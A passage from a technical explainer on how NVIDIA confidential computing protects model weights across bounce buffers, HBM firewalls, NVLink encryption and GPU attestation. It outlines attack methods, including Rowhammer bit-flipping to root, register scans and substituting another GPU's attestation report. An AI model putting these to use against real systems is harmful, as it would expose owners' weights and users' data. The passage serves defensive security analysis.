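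The H100 tests show that the host can read message headers, queue pointers, semaphores and signed but unencrypted commands in shared memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that the bounce buffer "contains only encrypted data" is therefore wrong for shared memory as a whole, but it may be true if "bounce buffer" means only the space that holds the data being transferred. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that NVIDIA's system secures "bulk data, but not always the context around it". The protection of bulk data matters far more to an owner whose main concern is theft of the weights.

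The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. It tested with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA has since moved to the 595 series, so the details may have changed.

### Letting the GPU into the VM

As well as adding exposure, bounce buffers require the CPU to encrypt every block in software. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* therefore recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer, which encrypts faster on recent processors. NVIDIA also lists the lower bandwidth between CPU and GPU among the causes of slowdown in its Blackwell Ultra benchmark. For weights, this mostly means a longer start-up, since they usually cross the link only once. Gu and colleagues also raise the security objection that developers have to decide which data to protect on each path and can miss some.

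Two standards would remove the need for bounce buffers. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) puts the encryption into the hardware at each end of the PCIe link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets out how a confidential VM accepts a device and gives it direct access to private memory. Together they would work roughly like this:

1. The host asks a trusted component on the CPU side, the TEE security manager, to connect to the GPU. On AMD systems this is firmware on a coprocessor, and on Intel systems it is software that runs in a protected CPU mode.
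2. The security manager opens an SPDM session with its counterpart inside the GPU, checks the GPU's identity and firmware, and arranges for encryption keys at both ends of the link.
3. The VM receives the evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. The GPU then reads the weights directly from the VM's private memory. The link hardware encrypts them on the way, and the CPU blocks devices that the VM has not accepted.

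A separate security manager installs the link keys, although a Linux driver could do so alone. According to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, the manager is used because a confidential VM can later ask it to certify the device. The VM could not rely on certification from the host's own driver.

With this design, the weights would no longer need to pass through shared memory, and NVIDIA could move the exposed queues and semaphores into private memory too. Someone watching the link could still measure how much data crosses it and when. A GPU with malicious or faulty firmware can currently reach only the VM's shared pages, but it could reach the VM's private memory once the VM had accepted it under TDISP. Gu and colleagues note that this is why Intel's version requires the device to join the VM's trusted computing base.

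Owners should not count on this design yet. It needs support from the GPU, CPU, firmware, drivers and operating system, and from any PCIe switch in between. Among NVIDIA GPUs, only Blackwell and later are candidates. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP/IDE as an alternative for Blackwell in one passage and as a future option in another. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 mention only modes with bounce buffers, and Gu and colleagues found the same in the notes for the later 590 driver.

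Linux support is arriving in stages. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for link encryption and device authentication. *PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest: Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)*, posted the same month and built on an experimental branch, would let a VM on an AMD processor accept a device. Support for Intel processors was further behind. In March, Xu (2026) proposed link encryption for Linux 7.1 in the patch series *PCI/TSM: PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services*, and called the target "quite aggressive". That series does not yet let a VM give a device access to private memory, and a reviewer was still commenting on one of its patches in July, in *Re: [PATCH v2 15/31] coco/tdx-host*.

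NVIDIA's newer drivers still use bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid found them on Blackwell in June 2026 with driver 595.71.05. In August, NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* included a timing fix for "bounce-buffer CC modes". A model owner who rents a Hopper or Blackwell server should therefore assume that the weights pass through shared memory as ciphertext, unless the provider can show that TDISP/IDE works on that exact combination of hardware and software.

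## How are the weights protected inside GPU memory?

On Hopper, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while the model runs. NVIDIA says so in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, explaining that it considers this memory "secure against everyday physical attack tools". The weights therefore depend on GPU hardware that blocks outside requests to read the memory, and on chip packaging that makes the wires between memory and processor very hard to reach.

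Leaving the memory unencrypted avoids a difficult engineering problem. A language model reads most or all of its weights from memory every time it generates a token, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. VentureBeat puts that bandwidth at about 8 TB per second for each Blackwell GPU in a GB300 rack and about 22 TB per second for each Rubin GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured only about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path from CPU to GPU on a B200. To encrypt Blackwell's HBM without slowing the model, NVIDIA would need dedicated circuits about 800 times faster than that path. CPUs already encrypt their memory with dedicated circuits, so this is possible, but the circuits take up chip area and use power.

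### The compute protected region

When a Hopper GPU starts in confidential mode, it sets aside most of its memory as the compute protected region. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the small remainder holds encrypted command buffers and encrypted data moving between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver reserves a fixed 700 MB for this arrangement on a B200 with 183 GB of usable memory, regardless of the model's size.

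Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides give these rules for the region:

| Who wants access | What the hardware does |
|---|---|
| The host, over PCIe | A firewall blocks the whole region and most control registers |
| Another GPU, over NVLink | A second firewall blocks the whole region |
| The GPU's copy engines | They can move data in and out, but only with encryption |
| The GPU's compute engines | They can work inside the region but cannot read or write outside it |

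The restriction on compute engines prevents a faulty GPU program from writing the weights into unprotected GPU memory, where the host could read them. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU blocks any such attempt and reports a memory fault.

The region does not keep the weights from software in the confidential VM, which can still ask a copy engine to send them back.

The NVLink firewall matters even when a customer rents only one GPU. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes announced support for several confidential VMs on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU, so another customer may be using a neighboring GPU. The rules in the table cannot all apply in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where the GPUs exchange unencrypted data.

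Confidential mode disables the JTAG debugging interface because the firewalls would not stop someone who used it. The GPU's attestation report lets the owner check this without relying on the operator. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the state of the debug interfaces and the PCIe firewall among the things the report measures.

### A scan of four million register reads

Software on the CPU controls the GPU through a 16 MB window onto its registers, which are small storage cells for settings and status. In confidential mode, a feature called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of these registers from the host. A few have to stay accessible so the operator can manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what they all do.

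Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the entire window on an H100, four bytes at a time. They ran it with confidential mode off and then on, which took 4,194,304 reads each time:

| Result | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

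The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence from outside NVIDIA that the decoupler works.

Some of the openings have known uses. Asad and Grunseid report that the host sets the GPU's confidential mode through this window. Gu and colleagues found that it also exposes the pointer that moves when the GPU logs a memory fault. Neither would give the host any weights. The purpose of most of the 1,042 fields is still undocumented, and Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain what they do and why the host needs them.

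A zero in the scan can mean that the decoupler is hiding a register or that there is no register at that address. The program also only read the window, so a register that returns zero might still accept a write. A setting that the host could change unseen would be more worrying than a status value it could read.

The scan also did not cover the memory that holds the weights, so the evidence for that firewall is less direct. Gu and colleagues found that in confidential mode, NVIDIA's own driver cannot use its normal window into GPU memory and has to send small transfers through the GPU System Processor instead. NVIDIA would have little reason to build this slower route if the direct one still worked.

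### When the GPU erases the weights

After the confidential VM shuts down, the GPU stays locked and keeps its memory contents until the host triggers a reset. The reset wipes the memory whatever mode the GPU starts in next.

If the operator delays the reset, the weights stay in the locked GPU, and the operator would still have to defeat the lock or open the package to get them. Cutting the power would not help much either, because memory chips soon lose their contents without it. Attackers have chilled ordinary memory modules to slow this loss and moved them to another computer, but HBM is sealed in the same package as the processor.

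The GPU also erases memory while the VM is running. When the driver frees a large block, it splits the erasure into smaller pieces and sends SEC2 a signed command for each. After SEC2 overwrites the last piece with zeros, it flushes the GPU's caches so that no copy survives there. An owner who doesn't want to depend on the operator's timing can therefore have the model-serving software free the weights before the VM shuts down.

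Gu and colleagues traced the driver's part in these wipes while the GPU is running. The account of the wipe at reset comes from NVIDIA, but someone who controls a test server could check it fairly easily by filling the memory with a known pattern, resetting the GPU with confidential mode off, and searching for what is left.

### Does Blackwell or Rubin encrypt HBM?

Blackwell's B200 probably does not encrypt weights in GPU memory, though NVIDIA's documents do not confirm this. The best clue is in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes. They state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and that memory. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, describes a similar confidential mode but does not mention memory encryption.

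On the RTX PRO 6000, the wires to the memory run across the circuit board, where someone could try to attach a probe. On the B200 and H100, they stay inside the package. NVIDIA seems to encrypt the data on the exposed wires and rely on the packaging to protect data on the wires inside it.

The rest of NVIDIA's Blackwell material fits this reading. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on PCIe and NVLink but do not mention encrypted HBM. NVIDIA's post on Blackwell's performance attributes the slowdown in confidential mode to launching work and moving data from the CPU, and does not list memory bandwidth as a cause. That omission is weak evidence by itself, since a good hardware encryption engine might not slow the memory noticeably.

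Asad and Grunseid's paper should not count as evidence that Blackwell encrypts its memory. They write that confidential mode keeps the weights encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory, but their list of what is encrypted on their B200 system includes only bulk transfers over PCIe, the command channel and NVLink, and not the GPU's memory (HBM). They also say that they did not audit any security property.

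For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page says the rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". That could mean encryption, but the description also fits Hopper, which protects memory with a firewall. Until NVIDIA states otherwise for a particular product, an owner should assume that the weights are plaintext in HBM on all three generations.

HBM encryption would mainly help against someone who opened the package, not against malicious code in the confidential VM.

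### What it would take to open the package

To read HBM directly, an attacker would have to probe it while the model was running, since the weights disappear when the power goes off. The attacker would have to remove the cooler and the protective layers, keep a very hot chip running without its normal cooling, and attach probes to connections far smaller than those on a circuit board. A single mistake could destroy the chip, and there are many connections to probe, since each HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines and an H100 has several stacks.

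An attacker with a stable connection to a few lines could in principle collect the data a little at a time, because the weights stay the same for months and the GPU keeps reading them. However, in the 140 GB example each H100 holds only an eighth of the model, so the attacker would have to succeed on all eight GPUs or find the missing parts elsewhere.

NVIDIA classes this as a sophisticated physical attack and leaves it out of scope. That seems reasonable for most owners, because a thief with this much access would probably try something easier first, such as tapping the CPU's memory modules, measuring the GPU's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturbing its power supply to try to make the firmware skip a check. An owner who expects a well-funded government to have months alone with the server has less reason to be reassured, because the packaging makes the attack difficult but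 doesn't make the stolen data unreadable.

### Rowhammer reaches GPUs

Rowhammer lets software change data in memory without writing to it. DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM and in ordinary modules, stores bits as electric charges arranged in rows. A program that accesses some rows very rapidly can disturb a neighbouring row enough to flip some of its bits, so the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine.

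*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU. The attack used ordinary CUDA code to flip bits in every memory bank tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. When two users shared a card, one could corrupt the other's neural network and sharply reduce its accuracy from 80 percent. Turning on error-correcting code (ECC), as NVIDIA recommended, stopped the attack. ECC stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors.

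In 2026, University of Toronto researchers presented GPUBreach, an attack that could let an attacker take over the whole computer, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. GPUThor followed in August. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls it the first Rowhammer attack to defeat ECC on NVIDIA GPUs.

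The GPUThor team tested four Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory and hammered four memory banks on each for 24 hours per bank. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 for the earlier GPUHammer attack. The increase came from accessing some rows much more often than others and from discovering that the memory's built-in Rowhammer defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports an effective intensity 6.6 times that of earlier attacks.

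ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a protected chunk and detect two. If three flip, it can change the wrong bit and report no error. Triple flips are rare. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards. With ECC on, a day of hammering one bank of an A6000 caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset.

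With ECC on, the team also used an unprivileged CUDA program to get a root shell, which gives full control of the operating system. The Next Web reports this worked on all four cards, while The Hacker News describes the demonstration on the A6000.

### Could Rowhammer expose weights in confidential mode?

GPUThor did not attack a GPU in confidential mode, and none of the four cards it tested has HBM. As *GPUHammer* (2025) explains, NVIDIA uses GDDR in both client and server GPUs but reserves HBM for servers. GDDR and HBM differ in layout and defences, so flip rates on an A6000 are weak evidence for those on an H100. But HBM is still DRAM, and confidential mode does not make its cells harder to disturb.

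Confidential mode makes it much harder for the operator to carry out the GPUThor attack. The attack requires running a CUDA program on the target GPU, and the host cannot submit one because it does not have the session keys. Another customer cannot submit one either, as long as the owner's VM has the whole GPU.

The firewalls would not stop code inside the confidential VM from hammering, because all of its memory accesses would be legitimate and within the protected region. If someone adapted GPUThor to HBM, an unprivileged program might gain root in the VM, where the GPU driver runs, and then read the weights. This is speculative, but it matters to an owner who plans to run other people's code in the same VM as the model and rely on ordinary user permissions to separate them.

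An attacker could also damage the model instead of stealing it, by flipping bits of the weights in GPU memory. The authentication tags that protect the weights on PCIe don't detect this, because the GPU checks them only when the weights arrive. After that, the main protection against flipped bits is ECC, which is designed for accidental errors. The RTX PRO 6000's memory encryption might make the damage harder to control, since flipping a bit of ciphertext can scramble the data around it, depending on the encryption method.

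GPUThor advises customers to avoid sharing GPUs, restrict untrusted CUDA programs and monitor the ECC error counters. An owner can also follow this advice in a confidential VM, and a sudden run of memory errors on a GPU holding valuable weights would be a good reason to stop the workload and investigate.

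## What happens when the weights are split across several GPUs?

When a model is too large for one GPU, the links between GPUs carry intermediate results of its computation, and sometimes its weights. The 140 GB example model doesn't fit on one H100, so it can't use Hopper's single-GPU mode, which allows only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA described that limit as temporary in its August 2025 release notes.

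An owner can sometimes avoid the problem by fitting the weights on one GPU. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks them to about 35 GB, which fits on one H100, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A newer GPU could hold the weights without shrinking them, since Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of memory on a B200. But the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in NVIDIA's benchmark, at one byte per parameter, needs at least three B200s for the weights alone.

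For models that need several GPUs, the protection depends heavily on the generation:

| Mode | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs | What a tap on the links would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | None | Nothing |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | All 8 in the server | Plaintext | Activations, plus any weights copied between GPUs |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Volume and timing |
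| Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA describes one security domain of 72 | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Probably volume and timing |

### What crosses the links

Tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model, gives each GPU a slice of every large matrix. In every layer, each GPU computes a partial result from its slice, and the GPUs add their results together in a step called an all-reduce. The weights stay on their GPUs, and the links between GPUs carry activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a prompt.

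Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, and its activations are 8,192 two-byte numbers wide. With one all-reduce per layer, the data to be combined for each token comes to:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

Exposed activations mainly put users' prompts at risk, but an eavesdropper can also learn something about the weights from them. Someone who records each layer's inputs and outputs could try to train a copy one layer at a time, which should be easier than imitating the model from its final answers. This would still take a great deal of recorded traffic and computing, and the copy would only approximate the model.

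The weights themselves cross the links in some setups. A loading program might put the whole file through one GPU and pass each of the others its share. In the 140 GB example, that would send 122.5 GB over NVLink. Mixture-of-experts models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the busiest experts all sit on one GPU, the serving software may move or copy them to other GPUs to spread the load. Some training methods gather each layer's weights from all the GPUs every time they use that layer.

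### Hopper leaves the links in plaintext

Protected PCIe is Hopper's only confidential mode for using several GPUs together. It requires an air-cooled server with eight H100s or H200s and four NVSwitches, the chips that route traffic between the GPUs. The host must assign all twelve chips to the same confidential VM. The VM and the GPUs encrypt the data they send each other over PCIe, but the GPUs send data to each other in plaintext.

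Giving one VM the whole set of GPUs partly makes up for the lack of encryption on the links between them. No other customer has a GPU on those links, and the host no longer controls the switches, so a hostile administrator can't read the traffic with software alone.

A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical tap on NVLink could expose the data, but gives three reasons why it would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. The tap might also disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the customer could notice.

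These obstacles hinder a dishonest technician much more than a government that can build its own equipment or get it from someone in the supply chain. The third obstacle depends on the customer treating an unexplained slowdown as a possible attack. NVIDIA does not name NVLink in its stated goal for physical taps, so an owner shouldn't assume the company has promised to stop a tap on NVLink.

Someone who controlled one of the four switches, for example through malicious firmware, could see roughly a quarter of the traffic if the GPUs spread it evenly. They would still need a way to get the data out of the server. They might also be able to alter the traffic, because the links lack the authentication tags that protect PCIe transfers.

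The same forum reply describes Protected PCIe as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand. In its announcement of the mode, NVIDIA tells customers that they "don't need to make a trade-off between performance and security". The forum reply is more accurate, since the announcement also lists the removal of NVLink encryption, "to improve performance", as one of the mode's changes.

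An owner who has to use Hopper can reduce the exposure by loading each GPU's share of the weights directly from the VM over PCIe and turning off any feature that moves weights between GPUs. Activations will still travel between the GPUs in plaintext.

### Blackwell encrypts them in hardware

Blackwell's NVLink has built-in encryption circuits that run at or near link speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* An attacker tapping the wires should therefore get only ciphertext, but could still see how much data passes and when, as on PCIe. *NVBleed* (2025) identified with 97.8 percent accuracy which application was running by using NVLink's performance counters, though it did so from inside the same VM.

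Encrypted NVLink arrived later than NVIDIA's documents suggest. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but that month's release notes listed support for only one GPU per VM. In the forum thread, a user who gave a confidential VM eight GPUs reported that NVLink did not appear. The user was told that support would come in a later release, and eventually confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver.

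Not every Blackwell product supports confidential computing across several GPUs. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for containers includes the B200 for multi-GPU use but the RTX PRO 6000 only for single-GPU use. Container users must also assign every GPU on the host to the same VM, so they need the whole server even if the model would fit on four GPUs.

### Who controls the switches?

With Protected PCIe, the switches are assigned to the VM, and their firmware is part of the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's verification tools for this mode check both the switches and the GPUs. The mode supports only NVIDIA's NCCL communication library, which handles the data the GPUs exchange.

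Blackwell works differently. Its multi-GPU mode needs Fabric Manager, the NVIDIA program that configures the switches and decides which GPUs can reach each other. Nertney (2026) explains in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* that Fabric Manager can run in the customer's VM or in a separate maintenance VM, but the guide's instructions are to install it on the host. The host also loads a module for controlling the switches. If an operator follows the guide, the untrusted host therefore manages the links between the GPUs.

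Encrypting the traffic between GPUs protects the weights if only the GPUs hold the keys. A hostile Fabric Manager could then cut the connection or send data to the wrong place, but whoever received the data couldn't read it. If each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next link, the switch firmware can read all the traffic that passes through it, so the owner of the weights has to trust that firmware. A B200 board has two switches, and each GPU has nine links to each of them, according to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager documentation, so one compromised switch could then read about half the traffic.

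NVIDIA's deployment guide and white paper do not make clear which design Blackwell uses. Confidential mode blocks multicast, a feature in which a switch copies one GPU's data to several others. This is only weak evidence that the switches can't read the data, because Protected PCIe doesn't support multicast either, and its traffic is plaintext. The installation instructions are slightly better evidence because they put the host in charge of the switches, which would be odd if the switches handled customers' plaintext. An owner with valuable weights should ask NVIDIA which design it uses and, until there is an answer, run Fabric Manager inside the confidential VM where possible.

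### What encryption costs on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using the same GPUs and identical disks. Their paper names four "encrypted boundaries", but one of them, the loss of multicast, doesn't involve encryption.

| Boundary | Protection off | Protection on |
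|---|---|---|
| PCIe, large copies to the GPU | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 to 10 GB/s |
| Command channel, each piece of work sent to the GPU | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| NVLink, all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |
| NVLink, small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |
| Switch multicast | Available | Blocked |

The PCIe slowdown mostly affects start-up. The paper gives speeds of both 3.5 GB/s and 10 GB/s for this path in different places. Loading all 140 GB onto a single B200 would take 40 seconds at the lower speed and 14 seconds at the higher, compared with about 3 seconds without protection.

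The extra 12 microseconds on the command channel can add up, because a program may send the GPU nearly 200 pieces of work for each step of text generation. In a synthetic test, this made each step 2.4 times as long. Recording the whole sequence once and submitting it as a single unit, a technique called CUDA graphs, cut the slowdown to 4 percent. With eight GPUs in the confidential setup, the delay per submission was higher, at about 31 microseconds.

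Asad and Grunseid's table lists a 10 percent speed loss for all-reduce, but the two speeds they report give a loss of 16 percent. Software cannot remove this slowdown, although it can send less data. Because both runs used the same hardware, the slowdown is also indirect evidence that the links are encrypting data. It does not show whether NVIDIA handles the keys correctly.

The effect on a whole workload depends on how much of its time goes on communication:

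- A 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs lost about 3 percent of its throughput with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. On four GPUs it lost 1.5 percent.
- In single runs of the same model with 256-token answers, the loss was 14.4 percent. The GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt, and a short answer leaves little time to spread that cost over.
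- Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13 percent longer in two configurations. In a third, which used a lower-precision number format, it took 24 percent longer. The paper's headline range leaves that result out.

Splitting the model differently can reduce the performance penalty. With the attention layers divided between two GPUs, the penalty rose from 9.0 percent for 4,000-token prompts to 14.5 percent for 32,000-token prompts. For a different model, with a full copy of the attention layers on each GPU and only the experts spread out, the penalty fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent as prompts lengthened. The second split is an easy choice on Blackwell, but on Hopper the serving software may rebalance the experts, which would put weights on the unencrypted links.

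### Slow protection gets left off

These slowdowns matter for security because operators have to choose to accept them. Asad and Grunseid argue that if protection halved throughput, most operators would do without it. NVIDIA made a similar choice for all its customers when it removed NVLink encryption from Hopper. On Blackwell, training on eight GPUs in confidential mode loses nearly one GPU's worth of work. That is a real expense on a large cluster, but probably a small one compared with the value of a frontier model.

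Poorly configured software can make the slowdown look far worse. An unmodified version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput on a single GPU. With patches and CUDA graphs, a different model lost less than 1 percent in most tests. An operator who tried only the unmodified version might reasonably conclude that confidential computing was too slow.

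Engineers trying to fix such a slowdown may want to use the GPU's debug mode, as Asad and Grunseid did to time individual submissions. This was safe for them because they were running a benchmark. An owner should do this with a public model instead of the weights that need protecting.

### Beyond eight GPUs

Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory in total. A model that needs more has to span several servers. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and from there to the other GPU. The software in the VMs also has to encrypt the data before it crosses the network, or the operator could read it on the way.

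Vera Rubin NVL72 avoids much of this by joining 72 GPUs with NVLink in one rack. NVIDIA says the rack-wide confidential mode runs at close to unencrypted speed.

NVIDIA is shipping the Vera Rubin racks. It announced on 1 December that it was delivering more than 1,000 a month, according to a Korean news report, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a report from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, adds that CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius already have some running.

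It is less clear whether customers can turn on the rack-wide confidential mode. NVIDIA's product page names Rubin as a supported platform, but its list of GPUs supported for container deployments includes only Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink was also missing from the driver when NVIDIA first described the feature. An owner should therefore ask the provider to demonstrate the mode on a working rack before sending any weights.

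A rack also has more software to account for. According to NVIDIA's networking documentation, the switches in the Grace Blackwell racks that preceded Rubin sit in separate trays that run their own Linux-based operating system, which administrators can log in to. If Rubin's trays work the same way, it matters more who holds the NVLink keys, because if a switch could read the traffic, an intruder in that operating system might be able to reach data from all 72 GPUs.

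## What does a GPU attestation report prove?

A valid attestation report, which the owner checks before releasing the decryption key, shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode. It does not show which model the GPU is running, where the machine is, or which VM the GPU belongs to.

### One attestation, step by step

Gu and colleagues captured an H100's reports and certificates by intercepting NVIDIA's attestation tools and driver. The software that judges the evidence is called the verifier, and it works roughly like this:

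1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies its attestation certificate and its device identity certificate, and the kernel driver supplies three more, for the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root.
2. It swaps the driver's root certificate for a copy of its own, because a malicious driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. Then it checks the signatures that link the chain.
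3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It sends the GPU a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and requests a report. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, each holding a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. It checks the signature and the nonce. A report recorded last month would contain the wrong nonce.
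6. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (firmware stored on the card), and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions.
7. It compares the measurements with the reference values. Any mismatch is a failure.
8. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state, and it begins accepting work.

The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. If the firmware changes, the attestation key changes too. A separate identity key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip, signs a certificate for the attestation key.

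Revocation matters because a GPU's certificate may effectively never expire. In a sample result from Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, a Blackwell GPU's certificates are valid until December 31, 9999 (Intel, 2026). If someone extracted that GPU's private keys, NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificates to stop forged reports.

Neither a valid signature nor a match with the reference values guarantees that the firmware is recent. The verifier downloads the reference file for whichever version is listed in the report, so old firmware can still match. Until NVIDIA revokes the certificate for an old version's reference file, the owner can exclude that firmware only by setting a minimum version.

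The ready state protects against mistakes more than attacks. The security company CENSUS tested H100s on Google Cloud and found that after each reboot, the GPU did not accept work until the VM switched it to ready (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025). But the attestation report does not record this state, and Gu and colleagues describe the switch as the user's choice. An owner should rely on withholding the decryption key instead.

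### Which checks depend on NVIDIA's servers?

The owner can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or use a local verifier. Both routes need NVIDIA's online services:

| Task | With NRAS | With a local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the evidence | Software in the VM | Software in the VM |
| Supplying reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Confirming that certificates are still valid | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
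| Comparing the evidence and giving a verdict | NVIDIA | Whoever runs the verifier |

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a balance between local control and cloud support. The main benefit of local verification is availability. Intel warns that Trust Authority may return an error if NRAS is down or slow, which would delay loading the model but would not expose its weights.

NVIDIA labels the NRAS route "Most Secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label is only partly convincing, since the owner has to trust NVIDIA's certificates and reference values whether they use NRAS or a local verifier. Where the verifier runs matters more. If a local verifier runs inside the VM, someone who has tampered with the VM can make it report a pass without checking anything. NRAS signs its results, so the owner can check them from outside the VM. Running a local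 verifier on a machine that the owner controls would also solve this problem.

### What the measurements leave out

The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and settings, not the work it is doing. A user asked in the NVIDIA forum thread *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran* whether a report could identify the process, container or model on the GPU. Neither Gu and colleagues nor CENSUS describes anything in the report that would identify these. A GPU serving the owner's model and a GPU running a program that copies the weights out could produce equally valid reports.

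The report does not cover the kernel driver either, although the results include a "driver" version and a "driver" reference file. According to CENSUS, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the key negotiation, and the GPU would still pass attestation.

The CPU's attestation has to fill both gaps. Intel's version, called a quote, contains a measurement of the VM's initial firmware, plus four registers that record what loads afterwards. CENSUS recommends adding Linux features that check the driver and the rest of the disk against known hashes. The owner can then tell which driver and which model-serving program the VM started with.

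### A genuine report from the wrong GPU

A GPU report includes the verifier's nonce and can be traced to a specific GPU, but it does not identify the VM that requested it. An attacker could exploit this with two machines. The machine meant to receive the weights has a GPU with its protections off, and the other has a genuine GPU in confidential mode. When the nonce arrives, the attacker forwards it to the second machine and returns that GPU's report. The report is fresh and passes every check, but the weights go to a GPU whose memory the host can read. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on CPU memory, used borrowed GPU reports in this way.

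The attack requires tampered software in the VM, or a forged CPU quote for an unprotected VM. An untampered driver negotiates keys with the GPU the VM will use, and untampered attestation software requests the report from that same GPU. If the CPU quote is genuine and contains the right measurements, the attacker has no obvious way to substitute another report. If the attacker can forge CPU quotes, the GPU report adds very little protection.

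In its April 2025 test, CENSUS linked the two attestations by hand because Intel's combined service did not work on Google Cloud at the time. A program in the VM created a certificate for its network connection and put the certificate's hash in the CPU quote. The client checked the quote and connected using that certificate. The program then confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode and not in developer mode, and returned a signed GPU result over the same connection. The client still had to trust the measured program to query the right GPU and to choose a fresh nonce for the GPU report.

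Overall, CENSUS found that attestation generally worked as intended, and many of the weaknesses it reported were on the CPU side:

- Google's tool could reproduce the measurement of the VM's firmware, but the source code was not public, so customers couldn't tell what the measured firmware did.
- Outsiders had no way to rebuild Intel's TDX module and compare its measurement.
- Intel can derive the private key that certifies quotes, so it could in principle alter a quote and sign it again.
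- A bug in Intel Trust Authority showed why clients should compare the service's results with the original quote.

CENSUS used early-access machines, so Google and Intel may have fixed some of this since.

### Three ways to join the reports

One remedy is to put the GPU report inside the CPU quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Manifold Labs service that rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous providers. Software in the VM collects the GPU reports and places them in the quote's user-data field, which holds only 64 bytes and so presumably contains a hash of the reports. Intel's signature then covers both the quote and the GPU reports, so nobody can substitute a different GPU report afterwards. But the software in the VM still chooses which report to include, so this remedy works only if the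 CPU measurements show that the VM is running the right software.

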